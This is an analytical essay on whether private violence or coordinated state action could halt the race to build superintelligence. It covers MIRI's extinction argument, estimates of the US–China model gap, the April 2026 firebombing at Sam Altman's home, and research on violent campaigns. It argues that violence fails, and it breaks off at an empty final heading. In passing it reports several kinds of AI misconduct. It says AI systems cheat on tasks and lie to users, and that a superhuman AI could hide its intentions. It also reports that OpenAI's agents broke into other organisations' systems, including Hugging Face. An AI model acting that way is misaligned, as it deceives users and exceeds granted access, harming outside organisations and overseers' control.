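# Could violence or coordinated state action halt a race to build superintelligence?

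## What halting the race would require

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build ever more capable AI, and many developers openly aim to build systems that surpass people at every kind of mental work. Some researchers believe that whoever builds ASI first will get everyone killed, and they want the race stopped before anyone does. People have tried or proposed ways to stop it that range from attacks by individuals to sabotage by a single government to a ban that the great powers enforce together.

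### Why some researchers fear superintelligence

Much of the case for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) summarise its argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can tell from the weights what goals the system has, or change them to give it different goals. Meanwhile, AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and they already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Once AI can do AI research by itself, it might produce something substantially superhuman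 within months or a few years. Such a system, with goals its makers never chose, could wipe out humanity on purpose, for example to prevent people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Much depends on whether developers could learn from a failure, as engineers usually do, and try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, expects that some methods of control will work on weaker AI and then fail on much stronger AI, and that a superhuman system could hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. People in the industry reply that early, manageable AIs could do the safety research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they would not rely on it, because an AI weak enough to be safe may also be too weak to solve the problem.

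Many experts are less worried than MIRI. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Most put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, below 10% if AI came to outperform humans at everything, though 38% put it at 10% or more. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, has said 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10 to 25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Experts also disagree about timing, with some forecasters expecting AI research to be automated between 2028 and 2033, while other researchers think superintelligence is decades away or that current methods will never produce it. Governments that doubt the danger will not sacrifice much to avert it.

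### The competitors and the gaps between them

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan also have their own model families. Gul counts this as a national strength because the Chinese field has "no single point of failure", but it would also make the race harder to stop. Gul also notes that Chinese companies care more about practical applications than about moonshots, so most of them may not be trying to build superintelligence, but a halt would still have to cover them if they were able to build it.

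The leading American AI companies are sometimes only weeks apart in capability. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Google DeepMind took the top score from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back sixteen days later.

The gap between the two countries is longer, though estimates of it vary. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, whose analysis appears in the Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten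 on tests with secret ones. He suspects that Chinese labs tailor their models to the published tests, possibly unintentionally.

Other analysts see hardly any gap between US and Chinese models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, based on a benchmark where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. These percentages are compatible with a lag of several months, because half a year of progress may add only two or three points on a test where the best models all score near the top.

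Sources also disagree on whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI sees it widening, while the index of the research firm Artificial Analysis shows it fairly steady. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it shrank, from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven by July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The latest figures favour the Americans. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave a lag of three to six months that might grow to nine. Half a year, give or take a few months, seems a fair working figure, but it covers only released models,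 and a company's best system may be one that outsiders have never seen.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up within a couple of years. An actor that caught up would only have reached the level where the leader stopped, and nobody knows how far beyond that level superintelligence is.

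Six months could also be too low because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many observers believe that distillation accounts for some of Chinese developers' speed, though several of the companies deny using it. If the observers are right, a pause by the leaders would leave the followers with nothing newer to copy, and they would have to do the harder work themselves. That might extend the six months, but it would not make the followers stop.

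### Chips, algorithms and researchers

Progress in AI depends on three inputs: chips, algorithms and the people who do the research. Some are much easier to control than others.

Chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips, and sixteen of Nvidia's H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard chips as the most convenient place to apply control because large collections of them are detectable, they are easy to count, and their supply chain is concentrated. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that China's abundant electricity cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory.

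The chip supply chain may not stay this concentrated. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul, and DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's. Barnett and Scher themselves warn that countries could eventually build their own chip industries, which would remove the control that concentration now offers.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, so a limit on chips alone gets weaker over time. Algorithms are also far harder to control than chips. Inspectors can't count them, and an employee who understands a company's secret method can take it to their next job. Several Chinese developers also publish the weights of their models for anyone to download.

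Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI. Many of them work in the United States, including a large share of those born in China. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at such institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount. Governments could plausibly monitor a group this small, but its size doesn't make any one member indispensable. Yudkowsky thinks that if the person about to make the next advance died by accident, someone else would make a different one a few months later. He says the same of companies, because if one were ruined, its surviving competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed.

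### Halting, delaying, and who does it

A halt means stopping every project that could reach superintelligence, for as long as the danger lasts. Barnett and Scher describe a worldwide moratorium that ends only when the field has justified confidence that it can continue safely, which might take decades. A delay postpones superintelligence but leaves the projects and the motives behind them in place.

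Yudkowsky sees little value in delay. He argues that if 5% of AI research were shut down, everyone would still die, only slightly later. Even the 5% figure overstates the delay, in his view, because research does not speed up or slow down in proportion to the number of researchers. His conclusion follows if disaster is close to certain, but someone who puts the risk at 10% has more reason to value extra time, since safety researchers might use it to reduce the risk. Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI also see possible benefits in delay. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, and Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could stop first and use its lead to negotiate with everyone else.

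Who stops the race also matters. Uncoordinated violence means unlawful attacks by individuals or small groups without state authority. Unilateral state action means sabotage, killing or bombing by one state, or a few, against another's programme without an agreed rule. Coordinated state action means rules that several governments agree, verify and enforce together, with force as the last resort. Any of the three could involve bombing. Yudkowsky distinguishes them by whether people can foresee the force and avoid it. A developer who knows that a treaty forbids a certain data centre can decline to build it, but has no such choice when a stranger attacks.

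### Four tests

Anything that claims to stop the race, whether an arson attack or a treaty, has to answer the same four questions.

1. Does it reach every project? A superintelligence built in Iceland would be as dangerous to a Californian as one built in California.
2. How long does its effect last? If the safety problem takes decades to solve, an obstacle that developers can get around in a year does little.
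3. Would others see a violation in time? This depends on breakout time, meaning how long a state that abandons an agreement needs to build what the agreement forbids. Inspectors who need a year to notice a six-month project are useless.
4. Would those who must act do so, and without causing something worse? Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. And a war between nuclear powers would be a strange way to save the world.

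An action can do well on one of these requirements and badly on another. Bombing a data centre stops the work in that building, but it may also convince every other government to put its own data centres underground.

### Why "reliably" is a high bar

If a plan has to succeed many times, even a high success rate on each attempt can leave it likely to fail. The figures below illustrate this with made-up inputs, and nobody has measured the real ones. They assume that each success or failure is independent of the others.

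| Illustrative assumption | Chance that nothing gets through |
|---|---|
| Ten projects, 90% chance of stopping each | 35% |
| Ten projects, 99% chance of stopping each | 90% |
| Thirty projects, 90% chance of stopping each | 4% |
| A ban with a 2% chance of failure every year, over 20 years | 67% |
| A ban with a 5% chance of failure every year, over 20 years | 36% |
| A ban with a 0.5% chance of failure every year, over 20 years | 90% |

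In the first row, a saboteur with a 90% chance of stopping each of ten targets has a 35% chance of stopping them all (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). With thirty targets, which is not an unreasonable number given the size of the Chinese field, the chance falls to about 4%. The same calculation applies to bans over time. A treaty with a 2% chance of breaking down each year has about a one in three chance of breaking down within two decades.

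Real failures are not independent, which can make the chance of stopping every project much higher or lower. Suppose again that each of ten projects has a 90% chance of being stopped. If a single factor decides the outcome for all ten, such as whether controls on the chip supply hold, the chance of stopping them all rises to 90%. If instead each success drives the remaining developers into hiding, the chance could fall well below the 35% expected under independence. In the worst case consistent with these numbers, exactly one project always escapes, with each equally likely to be the one, and the chance of stopping all ten is zero.

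Something similar is true of bans. One state's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat, so failures would tend to cluster. The yearly risk would also change over twenty years, rising as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a cheater needs and falling if inspectors got better at their work. If the other parties notice a breach early enough, they may still be able to shut the project down before it produces a superintelligence.

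## The attacks on Sam Altman's home in April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set a gate on fire, but security staff put out the flames and nobody was hurt. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he wanted to kill Altman and feared AI would drive humanity extinct. If they are right, this was uncoordinated violence aimed at the AI race.

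There was also gunfire at the home two days later. Nobody has shown that it was connected to beliefs about AI, so it isn't evidence of what such beliefs lead to.

### The charges and the defence

The firebombing is well documented. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California published images that it says show Moreno-Gama throwing the device and later hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. It alleges that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police also found a document on him in which, according to prosecutors, he admitted trying to kill Altman, argued for killing the heads of other AI companies and their investors, and asked others to join him.

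According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), officials say the man charged wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example". He seems to have hoped for imitators, so the plan officials attribute to him did not depend on Altman being irreplaceable.

Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, which carry 19 years to life and include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. Federal prosecutors also charged him with attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The US Attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

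Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She told the local NBC station that Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI and had acted during a mental health crisis, as reported in SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

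The two sides argued over this at a bail hearing in mid-May, which Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* covered. Ward described a community college student who worked at a pizzeria, had no criminal record and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor described weeks of planning and said it was "frankly luck" that nobody died. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in custody, saying it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently".

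Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but it leaves open whether he acted alone.

On 8 July a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which offers some defendants treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers were not pursuing it at the time. His lawyers say he was in acute psychosis on the night of the attack. No court had convicted him by then, and his intent and state of mind remained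 in dispute.

### How Altman and the campaigners responded

Altman wrote a blog post the same night and included a photograph of his husband and small child, hoping it might deter the next attacker. A magazine had just published an unflattering profile of him, and he wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". But he also conceded that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern, that the fear of AI was justified, and that OpenAI needed to behave more predictably now that it was no longer a start-up. He asked for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally", according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026).

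Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. About two years before the attack, Moreno-Gama had joined the Discord server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though somebody had flagged one as "ambiguous".

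The position of Stop AI, another protest group, is less clear. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay Eliezer Yudkowsky published after the attack, had heard that both Stop AI and PauseAI had rejected Moreno-Gama's open interest in violence. This second-hand claim does not fit well with PauseAI's own account, which describes a single ambiguous message.

The attack also started an argument about speech. Some people claimed that criticising AI amounts to "stochastic terrorism", since sooner or later somebody unstable will act on it. Yudkowsky answers that a movement's leaders owe the public a plea for calm, which they gave, and that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of every mentally ill person who hears an argument. He also accuses some accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible, of goading their opponents towards violence because they know violence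 would discredit those opponents. A commenter pointed out that one of the posts he quoted was a joke making the same point he was.

### What changed afterwards

Very little changed that anyone can trace to the firebomb. In November Altman was still running OpenAI and still defending "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing AI systems in stages and learning from their use in the real world. He said the company had moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work. But Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) says the reason was that OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

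Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI had also paused work on its most capable models by the autumn, and that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to keep the pause until independent oversight existed. That pause, too, followed the escapes of the company's agents. The escapes did far more to slow OpenAI than the firebomb attack on Altman's home.

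The rest of the industry carried on, and Anthropic and its Chinese rivals had released new models by late November. None of this is surprising after an attack that damaged a gate, and it is weak evidence of what a deadly attack would do. It is harder to know whether AI executives now have more protection, because companies have good reason not to disclose their security measures.

The attacks may have harmed public debate more than the industry. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, warns that violence turns technical disputes into crime stories. The reports from San Francisco fit that description. They discuss kerosene and psychiatry at length and hardly mention whether AI might kill everyone, although that is to be expected of court reports.

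### Why Yudkowsky thinks violence cannot work

Yudkowsky believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, so it would be hard to accuse him of underrating the stakes. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that high stakes don't make violence effective. "Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer," he writes, however sure a parent is that their child has it.

He starts from the premise that a ban must hold everywhere. Cities can reasonably set different rules for products that endanger only their buyers or, like cigarettes, people nearby as well, but a superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet. When the backers of a proposed American ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that AI in a foreign data centre could take their jobs or kill them just as easily. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar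 rules.

Leaders and laboratories can also be replaced. Yudkowsky expects that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided the work was too dangerous and tried to shut his laboratory, Google would fire him and appoint somebody else. If Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, closed down its AI research themselves, the researchers would leave for other companies. An attacker lacks even the lawful authority that these men have over the work, and he leaves the staff, the chips and the trained models in place.

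Even if a whole company collapsed, its competitors would simply take over its chips. When Yudkowsky wrote, Nvidia was worth about $4.5 trillion because customers wanted more of its AI chips than it could supply.

In Yudkowsky's view, partial success against superintelligence, such as stopping 5% of research, saves nobody. He contrasts this with other kinds of activism. Preventing one coal plant makes the world slightly less warm, and preventing ten does about ten times as much good.

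Only a law backed by states could reach every developer, and such a law needs public support. Violence frightens the public, and Yudkowsky thinks people are right to be frightened. He adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least in countries with functioning police, but he gives no source, and several commenters asked him for one. He also draws a comparison with 1945, when people who feared that the spread of nuclear weapons would end in nuclear war built a coalition for controls on the weapons, and did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it.

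I think the strongest part of this argument is that a single executive or researcher would be replaced, but that point is weaker for the field as a whole. If every capable laboratory stopped at once, nobody would be left to take over, which is why a worldwide ban could work in principle. Private violence cannot stop them all, because it would have to defeat the police and armed forces of every country that wants to keep its laboratories, including the United States and China.

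Some readers disliked this approach. One commenter observed that arguing at length that terrorism is ineffective makes ordinary people nervous, because they expect to hear that it is wrong and wonder what the author would say if it worked. Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that he holds to a rule against letting the ends justify the means among humans. The argument that violence is futile supplements that rule and is meant for people who aren't persuaded by the moral argument.

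The comparison may not move would-be attackers either. Another commenter pointed out that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on AI, so a would-be attacker wouldn't recognise his own thinking in it. He would be more like a parent who attacks cigarette smokers to keep a daughter's cancer from coming back. And if Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyers say, a better analogy would probably not have helped.

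### Whether slowing the laboratories would be enough

Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on the claim that delay is nearly worthless. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* disagreed, writing that if Google's laboratory closed while Google was winning, the world might gain months in which to pass laws or make progress on safety. The commenter was defending lawful local campaigns, but an advocate of violence could make the same argument. Anyone who thinks the danger is serious but is not nearly certain of it should give the argument weight, because a few months might matter a great deal if they came just before a treaty or a breakthrough in safety research.

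One man with a firebomb could delay the race very little. If one of the leading American companies vanished overnight, another might reach the same point within weeks, perhaps sooner with the first company's chips. Losing a chief executive would cause a shorter delay still. Even if every American company paused, the delay might last only the six months or so that a Chinese developer would need to catch up.

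Losing the leading developer might also slow any followers that copy its models. But that effect would have to be very large to extend a delay of weeks to the years or decades that solving the safety problem might take.

Those weeks have to be weighed against the damage to everything else that might delay superintelligence. Another commenter answered the point about local campaigns by distinguishing those that help build a coalition with power over the whole problem from those that make such a coalition harder to build, and put political violence in the second group. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists many ways this could happen. Politicians would cancel meetings with safety advocates, laboratories would cite security to end outside audits, and colleagues would see employees who raised concerns as threats. It also predicts that China would refuse to deal with a movement linked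 to violence. I doubt this, because in treaty talks China would be dealing with the American government, not PauseAI. The other predictions are also guesses, but they seem like reasonable ones about how frightened institutions behave.

One critic of the LessWrong essay did not think the public would blame peaceful campaigners for a stranger's crime, since violence would probably come from a separate faction and radical environmentalists have not done much harm to ordinary climate groups. The April attacks gave some support to both sides. PauseAI had to explain a man's old chat messages within days of his arrest, but Altman, who had more reason than anyone to blame AI critics, called their concerns valid.

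### Whether fear could change the incentives

An attacker who thinks Altman is replaceable might still hope to frighten whoever comes next. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, trying to reconstruct such a person's reasoning, suggested that people run AI companies for money and prestige and don't want to die violently, so fewer would want the job if it became dangerous enough. The document that prosecutors describe calls for others to join in, which fits this reasoning better than the idea that one death would end AI.

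Another commenter pointed to the 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The commenter wrote that many Americans sympathised with the killer, and that the crime started a debate about health insurance and arguably helped to change policy for a while. It is doubtful that the killing changed much, and earlier campaigns of violence are a better guide than one recent murder. The cases also differ because a frightened insurer can treat its own customers better whatever its rivals do, while an AI company that slows down out of fear leaves the race to competitors that are less frightened or are based in Beijing.

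Fear would probably also drive out many of the more cautious people, and *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that the leaders who remain would be more secretive and more comfortable with confrontation. It also argues that leaders who feared for their lives would hurry, hoping to reach safety through a technological lead. That claim is speculative. Altman first responded by asking for calmer language, and nothing he has said in public suggests that the firebomb made him rush or slow down.

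If governments see AI as vital to national security, they can guard the laboratories or move the work into secret facilities, out of reach of protesters and regulators. An executive's fear would then matter much less, and a law to stop the work would be harder to pass.

### Lawful force and state force

The most philosophical objection concerns the legitimacy of force rather than its effectiveness. Yudkowsky distinguishes avoidable from unavoidable force and uses the distinction to separate states from private attackers. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted the distinction but denied that it separates states from everyone else. The commenter argued that when the English Parliament took up arms against Charles I, its force was legitimate because it upheld norms that the king was violating, and that its official standing mattered little. The commenter added that states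 often use force capriciously.

A reader in Russia also made the second point, writing that Russian laws are so broad that everyone has broken one, and the authorities can punish whomever they like. People can't avoid that kind of force by learning the rules.

I think the objection succeeds against the definition. Yudkowsky partly concedes it, since he calls predictable force the ideal of a well-run state and notes that not every country meets that ideal. If a ban on superintelligence depended on governments that ignore their own laws, its enforcement could be as arbitrary as vigilante violence.

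The objection gives much less support to the private attacker. Unlike Parliament, which could raise armies, pass laws and govern a country afterwards, a man with a Molotov cocktail cannot publish a rule, inspect a data centre in China or promise a developer safety in return for compliance. Even if some non-state force is legitimate, this kind fails the test the objection relies on, because it gives the target no rule to follow.

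Another commenter asked what people should do when lawmakers refuse to act, noting how much money technology companies can spend on lobbying. The best reply was that changing the law against that opposition is hard, but much easier than defeating the American and Chinese governments in a fight over something both regard as a military priority.

### Lawful opposition to data centres

Local opponents lawfully blocked or delayed data centres in early 2026. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky applies the same replacement argument to them as to the firebomber. He writes that keeping a data centre out of a state may hold down electricity prices there for a while, but the Earth has plenty of land and the chips will go somewhere else.

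Whether the capacity moves elsewhere depends on what is scarce. If developers are short of chips, as Yudkowsky assumes, the chips meant for a cancelled building can go to another county or country, and the world's total hardly changes. If they are short of sites with enough electricity, a refusal can leave chips unused, and enough refusals would slow the whole field until somebody built more power stations. Counting blocked projects isn't enough to tell which is happening. One would also have to track the chips and check whether the same company opened the same capacity elsewhere, and how much later.

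Even if all the capacity moves elsewhere, local campaigns can build on one another in a way that attacks can't. The commenter who defended them argued that each one makes it easier for the next town or country to do the same, until there are enough of them to press for an international agreement. The proposed national ban is a small example. It began as a purely domestic measure, but after talking to Yudkowsky, its backers extended it to chip exports, which at least addresses where the capacity would otherwise go.

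## What earlier campaigns of violence achieved

Between 1978 and 1995 the American mathematician Ted Kaczynski attacked people he associated with modern technology. His 16 bombs killed three people and injured 23. The victims included a computer scientist, a geneticist and the owner of a computer shop, so his campaign is probably the closest precedent for trying to stop a technology by attacking the people behind it.

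Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial society. In a text of about 35,000 words, he argued that technology was destroying human freedom and that piecemeal reform could not save it. He offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published the manifesto, and the Washington Post printed it in September 1995. His brother recognised the ideas, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski the following April.

The research Ted Kaczynski opposed continued despite his bombing campaign. His bombs seriously injured the geneticist Charles Epstein and the computer scientist David Gelernter in June 1993, but both returned to work. The Human Genome Project started in 1990, during the campaign, and finished ahead of schedule in 2003. Personal computers and the web spread around the world in the same years. Nobody has shown that the bombs delayed any of this, though a short delay in one laboratory would be hard to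 detect.

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage from Kaczynski's manifesto in a widely discussed essay. Joy had come across the passage in a book by Ray Kurzweil, an enthusiastic advocate of intelligent machines. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but took part of his reasoning seriously. The essay urged scientists to give up some dangerous lines of research, but no field stopped work as a result.

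Kaczynski worked alone and had no movement behind him, so his failure is weak evidence about what a larger campaign could do. Political scientists and economists have studied hundreds of other cases, but almost none involved a technology.

### Campaigns against governments

The best-known evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. It compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference largely to the size of the campaigns, because far more people will join a march than an armed group, and a large crowd is more likely to win over soldiers and officials.

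The comparison has two weaknesses. Campaigns often mix methods, so researchers must decide whether a movement with a peaceful majority and an armed fringe counts as nonviolent. People also don't choose their methods at random. They may take up arms because the regime shoots protesters, in which case a peaceful campaign might have failed there too. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for differences between regimes, but no such adjustment can capture everything that drives people to violence.

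The violent campaigns that succeeded 26% of the time were mostly insurgencies with thousands of fighters. Small groups that attack civilians succeed much less often.

Abrahms (2006) studied the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He took 42 policy goals from standard descriptions of the groups and found that they had achieved three, or 7%. His scoring was fairly generous, since he counted partial successes, included victories from before 2001 and credited terrorism with all of them. Also counting goals on which a group had made only limited progress raised the rate to 17%. Economic sanctions, which few people consider a powerful tool, worked 34% of the time in the leading study of them.

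All three successes concerned territory. Hezbollah drove foreign forces out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and again in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka. The Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tigers in 2009, three years after the article came out. Groups that wanted to transform or destroy a society failed in all 22 attempts.

The choice of target mattered even more in Abrahms's data. The successful groups mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets, and those that mainly attacked bystanders and businesses never achieved a goal, even a modest one. He argues that this is because people infer an attacker's aims from the results of the attack. When a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society, whatever the group says it wants, and governments see no point in making concessions.

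Weak groups attack civilians because they can't fight an army, and their weakness could also be why they fail. Abrahms replies that anyone who blames weakness has conceded that such groups rarely get their way. That is a good reason not to join one, but it doesn't prove that attacking civilians caused the failure.

### Killing national leaders

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009), the study most encouraging to believers in violence, examines 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck, so the study compares countries whose leaders were killed with countries whose leaders survived an attempt. This is better than comparing countries with and without assassinations, because those without may be more peaceful to begin with.

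Jones and Olken found that a country whose autocrat was assassinated was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived an attempt. The change tended to last. They found no comparable effect when the victim led a democracy, presumably because democracies have rules for replacing leaders and the successor governs under the same constitution.

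Reason's *Kill Joy* (2008) took an earlier version of the study to suggest that "taking a potshot at your oppressor" might bring democracy. This misreads the study, which compares successful attempts with failed ones, not with making no attempt. Only about one attempt in five killed its target, so an average attempt would raise the chance of democracy by less than three percentage points compared with one that was certain to fail. If surviving an attempt makes an autocrat more repressive, even that small gain could disappear.

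Still, the study shows that one death can sometimes change a country's institutions. This result is evidence against the claims that individuals never matter and that political violence never has the effect its perpetrators want.

### Riots and voters

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studies how Black-led protests in the United States affected public opinion and voting in the 1960s. He found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats in presidential elections by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Violent protests shifted news coverage towards law and order, and he concluded that the riots after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968 helped Richard Nixon win that year's election.

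Counties with riots may differ from other counties in other ways, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate how riots affected votes. People riot less when it rains, and rain falls regardless of politics, so if dry counties later voted differently from wet ones, the riots are a plausible reason. Wasow estimated that violent protest reduced the Democrats' share of the white vote by about 5.6 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from less than one point to more than ten, but the 1968 election was so close that a small shift could have decided it.

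In *Do protests work?*, Michael Dickens (2025) reviewed this study and four others that used weather in a similar way. He rated Wasow's evidence on riots as medium quality, but his evidence on nonviolent protest as low quality because it comes from comparing counties without using weather. The weather method can also be unreliable. When researchers applied it to the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, rainfall seemed to affect the vote in six of nine periods when the protests had not happened, so Dickens left that study out of his pooled results.

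Dickens is 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts. He discloses that he gave money to PauseAI's American branch in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work. A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, who is probably Dickens, was also 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but put only a 40% chance on violent protests backfiring.

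Those last two numbers are reasonable given how little good evidence there is. In Dickens's review, the case that violence backfires in elections rests on a single natural experiment. Laboratory studies add some evidence. *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* describes an experiment in which 800 people read about clashes between white nationalists and their opponents. It tested whether violence makes a group seem unreasonable, which would reduce its support and help the people it is fighting. But what people tell a researcher after reading a short account may not predict how they vote.

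Abrahms's small groups that attack civilians seem a better comparison for the firebombing of Altman's home than uprisings or riots. The commenter argued that the firebombing resembles a protest more than an uprising, so the protest studies apply to it. It was certainly not an uprising, but one man who allegedly tried to kill an executive doesn't much resemble a riot by thousands of people either.

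### Violence against abortion clinics

Unlike these studies, research on American abortion clinics measures whether an activity moves elsewhere when people attack its providers. In *Aftershocks*, Jacobson and Royer (2011) studied more than 300 acts of extreme violence against abortion providers between 1973 and 2003. They combined records of the attacks with data on abortions, providers and births to see whether clinics stopped offering abortions and what their patients did next.

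The violence reduced abortion services in the areas the attackers targeted, but many women travelled to clinics elsewhere. Once Jacobson and Royer accounted for this, the overall effect was "much smaller".

An attacker who counted every abortion prevented would see even a smaller effect as a success. The data also have gaps. They come from the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that tries to survey every provider in the country. Jacobson and Royer call the data nearly a census, but in 2000 the institute obtained data for only about 85% of the providers it surveyed, and frightened clinics might be less likely to reply. The study also can't easily show how many doctors never took up the work because they had read about the attacks.

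The violence also led the federal government to protect the clinics. In 1993 a gunman killed David Gunn, a doctor, outside a clinic in Florida. The following year Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, largely in response to his murder, according to Smith College's *NOW & THEN*.

### The case that violence works

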